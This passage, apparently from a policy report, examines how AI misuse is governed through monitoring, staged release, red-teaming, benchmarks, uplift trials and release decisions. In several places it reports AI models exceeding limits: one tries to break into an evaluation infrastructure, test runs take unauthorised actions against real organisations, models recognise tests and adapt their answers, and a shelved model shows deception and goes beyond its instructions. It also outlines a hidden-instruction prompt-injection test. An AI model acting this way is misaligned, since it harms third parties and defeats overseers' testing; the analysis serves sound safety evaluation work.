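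Companies refer some cases to the authorities. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material and situations in which a child may be in imminent danger. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. Both companies also share intelligence with authorities about some of the hackers and propagandists they find.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of investigation much easier than teaching a model to judge single requests, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests and sometimes a completed crime. For example, suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, and each request to write an urgent demand for payment doubles the odds of fraud. After one such request, the probability of fraud is about 1 in 5,000. After ten it is about 1 in 11, and after fifteen about 3 in 4. Real evidence accumulates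 more slowly, because the requests aren't independent. A firm's credit controller writes urgent demands for payment all day, so a person still needs to review the account before anyone closes it.

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the following six months. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page that collects data on account restrictions, quotes a figure of 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. In that period, 52,000 people appealed and 1,700 of them (about 3%) won. The low success rate may mean that Anthropic bans few people by mistake, or that its reviewers rarely reverse a decision. The totals don't show how many of these accounts belonged to dangerous people, since Anthropic also bans accounts for spam, for evading payment and for use from unsupported countries.

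### What the companies report finding

Anthropic alone banned more than three million accounts in those eighteen months, but the companies describe only a few cases in detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. The Russian operation ran a sham research centre in Latin America, and OpenAI rated it Category 5, higher than any operation it had disrupted before.

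The Russian case fits the argument from context well. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. They also used it to fake leaked documents, but Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original research by local employees. Those employees apparently worked in good faith and didn't know who was paying them. A propaganda filter would have found little to flag in their work or in a progress report. However, some claims about the operation's success come from what the operators told their superior, and they had good reason to exaggerate.

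In an earlier case, monitoring exposed an operation that mostly didn't use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators followed AI-written social media posts to a supposed institute in Israel. Of 36 articles they sampled from its website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. The social media posts typically reached few people.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from fraud to biological misuse. Six of its cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In a separate case, a single subscriber, probably a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system for about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The system could compile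 a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic banned the subscriber, which stopped further help with the design but didn't affect the finished system, because it runs on the intelligence service's own computers with other models.

*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported in September that criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate and enlarge their attacks. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools, and describes attackers moving from simple requests to teams of AI agents that act on their own. Anthropic also found that lone operators could now sustain campaigns that would recently have needed a skilled team. Google and Anthropic are competitors and drew on different records, so their shared conclusion is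 stronger evidence than either report alone, although both companies have security or AI products to sell.

These reports cannot establish how common malicious use is, because they leave out everyone the companies failed to catch and don't compare the cases with the total number of users or malicious attempts. If a company finds five operations one year and ten the next, malicious use may have increased, or the company may have become better at detecting it. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose cases that were notable and new rather than typical. Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that malicious activity is rarely limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models.

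### Staged release and vetted access

If a company learns from monitoring how people misuse its model, it makes sense to start with few users and expand. OpenAI tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. In February it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Holding a model back gives a company time only until somebody else builds an equivalent, and two young researchers had already released their own full-size copy of GPT-2 in August.

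Developers still release models in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, although that model looks harmless today and some researchers thought the caution was overdone even then. Staged release now often means vetted access, in which a provider checks who people are and what they plan to do before giving them a model or a riskier function. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities in this way. Vetted specialists can find where safeguards obstruct honest work, and defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the same help.

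A trial without misuse is weak evidence of how the wider public will behave. Suppose 1,000 vetted users work with a model for a month and none misuses it. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of misuse among people like them could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 30,000 people would misuse a service with ten million users. Vetted users also differ from the public, because the provider chose them for being trustworthy. The provider can learn a lot from them about mistakes and inconvenience, but very little about fraudsters.

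### Rules that come too late

People who are willing to commit fraud will also break an AI company's terms of use. X warned its users that making illegal images with Grok would have consequences, but the warning didn't prevent the harm. A written rule works as a safeguard only if the company can detect violations and act on them in time. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor found no reliable evidence of how well companies did this, because the companies disclosed so little. Companies now disclose much more, but the number of bans they report doesn't show what share of violations they detect.

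Companies could measure how often their monitoring detects misuse. Suppose a provider's own testers set up 200 accounts that imitate invoice fraud, without telling the monitoring team, and the team catches 150 of them within a day. The provider can then report that it catches about 75% of such fraud within a day. Real fraudsters may behave differently, so the figure would need regular updating, but an assessor could use it to estimate residual risk. Without such a figure, the assessor has no good reason to assume that a usage policy reduces risk by much.

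The speed of detection matters as much as the detection rate. In one intrusion Anthropic describes, the criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, an attacker used Claude for roughly three weeks in attacks on further organisations. A ban after three weeks can prevent the next attack but not the earlier ones. Monitoring therefore suits harms that build up over many requests, such as a scam run from the same accounts for months, but it is a poor main defence against sudden, irreversible harm.

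### Weights that nobody can monitor

Providers can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. Meta can end a criminal's licence for Llama, but it can't see the criminal's requests or turn the model off. Local models also weaken the rules of closed providers, as the Malian system shows. Anthropic could refuse further engineering help, but once the system was running on local models, no AI company could supervise its use.

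Supporters of open models can answer that later defences still work. A mail filter checks a link the same way whether the text came from ChatGPT, a downloaded model or a person. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer without knowing which model wrote the invoice. This answer is good where the harm has to pass through a checkpoint that somebody else controls. It is much weaker for a fake nude, which can humiliate someone as soon as a classmate sees it on a phone, before any platform can remove it.

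Narayanan and Kapoor admit that downstream defences also cost money, and that the people who pay usually aren't the ones who profit from the model. Everyone now has to be more suspicious of video, for example, because a realistic recording may be fake. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of these costs, but saw no legal way to make them do so.

For an open model, the assessor has to ask before release which outside safeguards exist and who runs them. If a company can name the email filters and payment checks by banks that would stop most invoice fraud, publishing the weights may add little to that risk. If it can't name any safeguards for intimate images, it should make sure the model is bad at producing them, since nobody will be able to step in later.

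### The price of knowing the context

The context needed to identify misuse is often private. To tell whether an email about an unpaid invoice is fraudulent, a provider would want to know who is sending it, who will receive it and what else the sender has been doing. To answer such questions better, the provider has to look at more conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, some of which include things those people haven't told their doctor.

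Governments can also obtain stored conversations. Anthropic explains that in national security cases, US authorities can request both the content of communications and information about them. It received between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives in 2024, which is few for a company of its size. But that number could grow, and people in countries with weaker courts face more risk. A dissident or a doctor with confidential records may well be safer using a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

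Providers can make monitoring less intrusive by having software check conversations first and showing one to a person only when there is a specific reason. OpenAI says it monitors with privacy safeguards and clear review processes, though users have to take much of that on trust. Providers can also keep records for less time, but investigators may then miss fraud that develops over months. Since full context and full privacy are incompatible, a reasonable compromise is to look more closely at accounts with risky functions, such as sending bulk email, than at accounts used for everyday requests, such as help with a recipe.

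### Who has to follow the rules

A company can also write a usage policy mainly to protect itself. If the policy forbids every harmful use, any harm that follows counts as the user's misconduct, and the company may later rely on the breach of terms in court. OpenAI's service terms make people who build customised chatbots "solely responsible" for the content they add and the output based on it, as between them and OpenAI. Many of those people are hobbyists or teachers who can't retrain the model, inspect its training data or see how it fails for other users.

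Still, it makes sense to pass some duties on. The pharmacy chain knows its customers and employs pharmacists who could check a dose, while the AI company does neither. Each rule should be judged by whether the person who has to follow it knows about it and can comply. A rule requiring the chain to have a pharmacist review the chatbot's answers before they reach the patient easily meets this standard. Small print telling a parent not to rely on medical answers fails to meet it while the product keeps giving those answers in a confident tone.

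## What red-teaming and other tests before release can show

A provider that relies on usage rules and monitoring can learn from how people misuse its system after release. Supporters of capability thresholds need to know before release which models require stronger safeguards, and product-safety engineers need to know which features to redesign. Both groups assume that tests before release roughly predict what will happen afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this for most misuse, because a model under test writes the same email whether the person asking is a supplier or a thief. The assumption is more likely to hold for honest mistakes than for determined attackers, and it also depends on the kind of test.

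### How red-teamers work

Red-teamers first agree on which version of the system they will test, what tools it can use, and whether its safeguards are on. They switch the safeguards off to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Testers leave the safeguards on when they want to find out what customers will get.

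Testers also need a threat model, which sets out who might cause the harm, what that person wants, and how much skill, money and time they have. A system that withstands a jealous relative who tries for one evening may still fail against a criminal group that spends a month on it.

The choice of testers affects what they find. A developer's own staff know the system best and can start early, but they share the assumptions of the people who built it, and their employer wants to launch. Subject experts can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. A tester who knows no pharmacology might report a chatbot for warning about a harmless pair of drugs and overlook a fatal pair. People whom a system could harm may notice things that staff and experts miss. A woman who has left a violent partner, for example, may see at once how he would use a people-search tool. Automated testers,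 usually other AI models, can write thousands of variations on a request overnight, but they tend to repeat familiar ideas. If another model grades the answers, it also makes mistakes.

Government institutes, which usually test under agreements with developers, are less exposed to commercial pressure. One of the largest is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within a government department. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute's first two years of testing covered cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

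Outside testers often get little time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, METR (2026) had API access over ten business days and ran five tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released earlier that month, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and used its own tests only as a supplement. In both cases METR was assessing whether the models would speed up AI research, but ten days is also short for a team looking for ways to misuse a model, because attackers can keep trying for as long as it is available.

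Access has since improved for at least one organisation. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

Testers grade each finding by how serious the harm would be, how much skill and time the finding took, and how reliably they can reproduce it. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives a dangerous dose in one of every 200 plain questions from parents. That failure is probably more urgent than a jailbreak that takes an expert nine hours and yields only what any medicine leaflet contains.

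After the developer has fixed a problem, the testers repeat the request that exposed it. They also try new ones, because a developer can train a model to refuse the exact examples in a report without removing the underlying weakness. The testers should also send ordinary requests, because a chatbot that refuses every question will pass every test for misuse but be useless to a carer who needs to know which drugs are dangerous together.

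The system card usually summarises the tests, the main results and the safeguards that the developer added. Developers have good reason to leave out the requests that worked, but outsiders then can't repeat the tests. Giving testers better access doesn't necessarily let the public check their findings either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers can check only part of the reasoning behind them.

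### Three tests of one chatbot

A plan that suits an attacker will tell a developer little about parents, and the reverse is also true. The pharmacy chain might plan these three tests for its chatbot:

| | Malicious use | Good-faith misuse | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | A would-be poisoner asks which drugs are dangerous together | A parent asks how much painkiller a child can have | A customer's uploaded document contains hidden instructions |
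| Testers | Pharmacologists and experienced red-teamers | 300 parents | Security engineers |
| Task | Get help that a web search wouldn't easily provide | Choose a dose for an invented child | Make the chatbot reveal an invented customer's prescriptions |
| What they record | Hours of skilled work before the first useful answer | Share of parents who choose an unsafe dose | Whether any of the invented data gets out |
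| Result that delays release | Useful help after little effort | More unsafe choices than pharmacists consider tolerable | A single leak |

The parents' test should not include pharmacists, and nobody should ask the participants to try to make the chatbot fail. The child in the test is invented, so nobody takes the medicine. The test records what each parent decides as well as what the chatbot writes, because a parent may misread a correct answer, or may notice that a wrong dose looks far too high and check the packet.

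Test results also depend on how the questions are worded. A staff member imagining a worried parent will probably include the child's age and weight, but a real parent at three in the morning may leave out both. One way to avoid this is to start from how people really talk to AI. RealityTest, which AISI published in June 2026, checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It draws on how real users ask the question, and covers speech and text in five languages. Testers could collect questions about medicines in much the same way.

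Testers who send the requests a poisoner would send also need to send harmless ones, such as a carer's questions, to see whether a safeguard stops the poisoner only by refusing everyone else as well. They also need a pharmacologist to judge how much an answer adds to information that is already easy to find.

The chatbot fails the test if it reveals its hidden instructions even once. If the engineers have properly cut its access to other customers' records, no prompt should get it to reveal the invented prescriptions.

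### Benchmarks

Benchmarks are the easiest evidence to collect. A developer can run thousands of questions on every new version and compare the scores with those of older models. A high score on questions the model didn't see in training is good evidence that it can do the benchmark's tasks. If the model fails at easy tasks even after capable testers have tried hard to bring out its ability, that is useful evidence that it can't do harder ones.

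When a model does well on the hardest questions available, the score no longer shows how far its ability extends. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and couldn't establish an upper limit. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, although it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR would have needed more hard tasks to set a limit from testing alone. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests of automated research had also "saturated", meaning that they could no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

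A score can also be too high because the model cheated. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and checked it against examples that people had identified. AISI treats the monitor's count as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some cheating. In one case, AISI accidentally set an impossible hacking task, and the model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but a tester who looked only at final scores could have missed it.

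Even an accurate score measures only the model. A person who wants to use its answers still has to ask the right questions, spot the mistakes and carry out the work.

### Expert probing

An expert who gets a system to do something harmful proves that the harm is possible. Developers can act on a single example without knowing how often the system fails that way, so expert probing is especially good at finding weaknesses to fix.

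Expert probing is much worse at showing that no weaknesses remain. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the safeguards of every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. But between generations of models, the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

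An increase in the hours of skilled work needed to bypass a model's safeguards is real progress, and for deliberate attacks those hours are more informative than the share of requests the model refuses. The extra work deters someone acting on impulse, but it is a small obstacle to an organised group, and once somebody publishes a method, the next person doesn't need to repeat the work.

### What no failures in 300 trials means

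Suppose all 300 parents choose a safe dose. The chain can then work out how strongly this result supports the claim that the chatbot is safe.

Let p be the true share of parents who would choose an unsafe dose. If each trial is independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

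(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 trials, the upper limit is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, roughly one in 20 such 300-trial tests would still show no failures.

If parents ask the chatbot 50,000 such questions a year, a rate of 1% would mean 500 unsafe doses. The perfect result can't rule that out, though there may be none. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, or five unsafe doses a year, the chain would need 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure among the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

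The rule works only if the trials resemble the use the chain wants to predict. If all 300 parents have children at university and answered the same advertisement, the result may not apply to grandparents or to people reading in a second language. Sending the same 30 questions ten times each gives much less information than sending 300 different questions. The limit applies to the version the chain tested, so it may no longer hold if the chain changes the model or rewrites an instruction.

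Attackers choose their inputs, which breaks the rule's main assumption that requests are random. Suppose a filter fails only on a kind of request that makes up one in 10,000. A test of 300 random requests has a 97% chance of missing it, and the testers will then correctly calculate an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate for random requests. But an attacker who finds the weak spot can tell others about it and use it every time, so the filter will fail on close to 100% of that attacker's requests.

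Testing a larger random sample of requests is a slow way to find weaknesses that a deliberate attacker could exploit. Testers do better to search for weak spots, follow up anything odd, and report how long skilled people searched and what they were allowed to try. A result such as "nobody found a way through in 2,000 hours" can't be converted into a probability, but it is better evidence of how the system would withstand attackers than a refusal rate on random requests.

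### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial measures how much a system helps people by giving it to some participants, withholding it from others and comparing how they perform. Benchmarks and expert probing don't measure this. In the formula for marginal risk, the trial measures p0 and p1, the success rates without and with the system, but it can't show how many people would attempt the harm.

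*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. The trial tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work related to making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Models were already outperforming experts on some written biology tests, but nobody knew whether this would help beginners do the physical work.

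The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI models. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

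The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no procedure. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The tasks were:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing
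- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four. The groups did not differ significantly on any individual task in the full sample either.

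The AI group did better on some secondary measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the four tasks after the pipetting exercise into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

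Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest reduction or more than a doubling. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. These models probably helped beginners make progress, but there is no good evidence that they helped many more of them finish.

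The participants' experience suggests why good benchmark scores didn't carry over to lab work. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for DNA assembly, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. People who used AI more heavily did no better in cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

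### What the trial leaves open

The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had hoped. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. With so few successes, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. The main result is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one that could still matter in a catastrophe.

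The trial left out several obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. The trial may therefore overstate beginners' chances of success. But it didn't test experts, teams or people with months of practice in using AI, all of whom might have got more from the models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

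Most importantly, the trial can't show that the models of December 2026 are safe. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 came out partway through. The study appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session, by which time developers had released newer models. An eight-week laboratory trial takes too long to repeat before every release.

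More recent evidence is less reassuring, though much more limited. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company has strong biological safeguards because it has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. He was defending the company's record against a critic, and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The statement can't be weighed like a published trial, which would include methods and numbers. Still, it is hard to dismiss because the company has commercial reasons to prefer weaker filters.

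Developers had reached a similar position before the trial appeared. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, because the models would have been in use for months before a trial could show whether the danger was real.

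### Observation after release

Only real-world use shows what people do with a system, including things no tester thought of. It provides the best evidence about actual harm, but when first deciding whether to release a model, an assessor has this evidence only for older models and must argue that the new model and its users are similar enough for it to apply.

In March 2026, METR examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. But it said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that nobody has before release. METR also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's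 abilities was a small survey of its own employees.

A lack of known incidents is reassuring only if someone would have noticed an incident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier that was part of the company's defences against chemical and biological weapons. After discovering the gap, Anthropic rated the past risk less favourably.

A search through records can miss things in the same way. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 records of hacking tests, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The scan had missed a group of records, and in August the company found a fourth case among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no others as serious. The second search justifies much more confidence than the first, but that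 confidence still depends on whether its filters flagged the right records.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise a test, and notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal one.

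A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. If it does behave differently, the results can mislead testers in two ways. If it refuses more often because it suspects a test, it will give real criminals more help than testers expect. If it performs worse at dangerous tasks, testers will underestimate what it can do.

A chatbot that detects when it is being tested would distort some of the pharmacy's three tests more than others. Real parents asking real questions look much like ordinary customers, so that test would be hard to detect. In the test with hidden instructions, a chatbot without access to other customers' records can't reveal them, whether or not it detects the test. The poisoner's test is the most vulnerable because it depends on how the model responds to an invented person with invented motives.

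Testers can reduce the problem by using realistic settings, or by reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The absence of such signs is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a model took the test for real use.

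Realism can also make tests dangerous. AISI used to give models internet access in its hacking tests so that they had a real attacker's tools. In tests of Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, the task was only to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Nine of 43 runs included unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

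AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after this. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them, and could resume most of its evaluations. The new limits are worth having because they protect people who never agreed to take part, but they also make the tests somewhat less like the attacks they are meant to predict.

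### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer can be right that a risk is low and still have poor methods for assessing it. In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but questioned the report's methodology. Their review concerned misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, and not people misusing Claude, but doubts about method can apply just as easily to an assessment of misuse.

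Anthropic's argument begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. This kind of argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

Anthropic's report acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert abilities and recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow. It also has a section on important limitations in how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models.

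Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR received its wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

METR reviewed another part of the report with more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is of limited use if careful people can't agree on whether a model has crossed it.

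The report's treatment of misuse may be harder still to check. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment more formally than its argument about chemical and biological weapons. When a formal argument is wrong, reviewers can point to the step that fails.

Developers can test whether their methods would detect a problem by creating one on purpose. The maker of an image editor could weaken the filter for one kind of sexualised image in a test copy, then give the copy to red-teamers without telling them about the change. If they find the flaw quickly, a later clean result from the same team is better evidence that the editor has no similar flaw. If they miss it, the company learns before release that its red-teaming can overlook the kind of failure it is supposed to find.

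## Who should decide whether a system is released

No test removes all doubt about a system, so before each release someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Even if every parent in the pharmacy chain's test chooses a safe dose, some customers may still choose an unsafe one. Whoever approves the chatbot accepts that risk on behalf of children who have no say in the decision.

One answer is that the developer should decide and publish its reasons, which is how most frontier safety frameworks work. Another is that the developer should decide under legal duties, as the makers of many ordinary products do. The most demanding answer is that a public authority should be able to delay or block a release, as medicines regulators can. Capability thresholds fit all three, since either a company's policy or a statute can set them. The question matters less to people who prefer to govern misuse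 through usage rules and monitoring, because they expect to correct many problems after release.

### The developer decides and publishes its reasons

The best argument for letting the developer decide is that it knows the most about the system. Its staff built the model, can test it for months and can quickly cancel a launch. A public body would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists, usually for less pay. If the developer publishes its reasons, outsiders can point out mistakes and compare it with its rivals.

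OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a few weeks before its planned launch, is a good example for supporters of this view. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception and that the model was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

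These problems were found in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users want, not in tests of what malicious users could do with it. A company's own interests favour caution about alignment. If an AI agent asked to tidy a database deletes half the records and hides the fact, the company selling it will lose customers, and its own staff will be using the same model. The victims of invoice fraud or fake nudes, however, are often not customers. OpenAI's decision is therefore good evidence that a developer will hold back a model that would fail its users, but weaker evidence that it would do the same to protect people who aren't its customers.

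The conflict of interest exists even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose that launching a month early would earn a company $200 million but have a 1% chance of causing $30 billion of harm to outsiders. If the company could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is $50 million, so launching early looks profitable. But the expected harm to outsiders is $300 million, so a manager who carefully weighs only the company's gains and losses will make the wrong decision for the public.

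Publishing reasons helps only if outsiders can check them. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which doesn't tell anyone where the bar was. Such vagueness is much more worrying when a company decides to release a model than when it holds one back.

### The developer decides under legal duties

A law can leave the decision to the developer but require it to assess the risks, record its reasons and tell the truth about them. The European Union, California and New York all do this for the most capable models.

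The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training. A company that signs must write a safety framework, assess the model, judge the remaining risk acceptable before putting the model on the market, and send a report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The company doesn't have to wait for the office's approval. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way.

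California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model by the day they deploy it. The report must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, closely follows California's law.

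| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due by release | A safety framework, a risk assessment and a report on the model | A published framework and a public report on the model | Much the same as in California |
| Who sees the documents | The AI Office; the public gets summaries where these would help to reduce the risk | The public, with redactions; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The public, with redactions; a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
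| Maximum fine | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcement in December 2026 | The Commission has had the power to fine since 2 August 2026 | The attorney general has been able to sue since 1 January 2026 | None yet; the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

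A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU. In California, the maximum fine for a single violation would equal about ten minutes of its revenue. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which gives the EU some of the powers that supporters of a public veto want.

Legal duties of this kind retain the benefits of the developer's speed and knowledge while penalizing dishonesty. A company can change a voluntary framework whenever it likes. California also allows changes, but a large developer must publish its justification within 30 days of a major change, and the state can fine it for violating its published framework.

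The main weakness is that the developer still sets its own standard, so a company can easily comply by promising little. The American laws also concentrate on catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Other laws have to cover smaller harms, such as a parent giving a child the wrong dose or classmates making fake nudes of a schoolgirl.

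### Use inside the company

If a report is due on launch day, officials have no time to act before launch. By then, the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that frontier companies first deploy their best models internally for weeks or months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

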